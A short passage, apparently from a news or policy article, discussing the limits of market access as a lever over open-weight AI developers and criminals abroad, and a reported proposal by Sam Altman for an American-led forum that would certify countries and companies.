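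But a country cannot use market access to control a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights, or a criminal abroad who runs them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Those that complied would get access to advanced models. This would give a country with no comparable models of its own a strong reason to comply, but would give China only a weak one.
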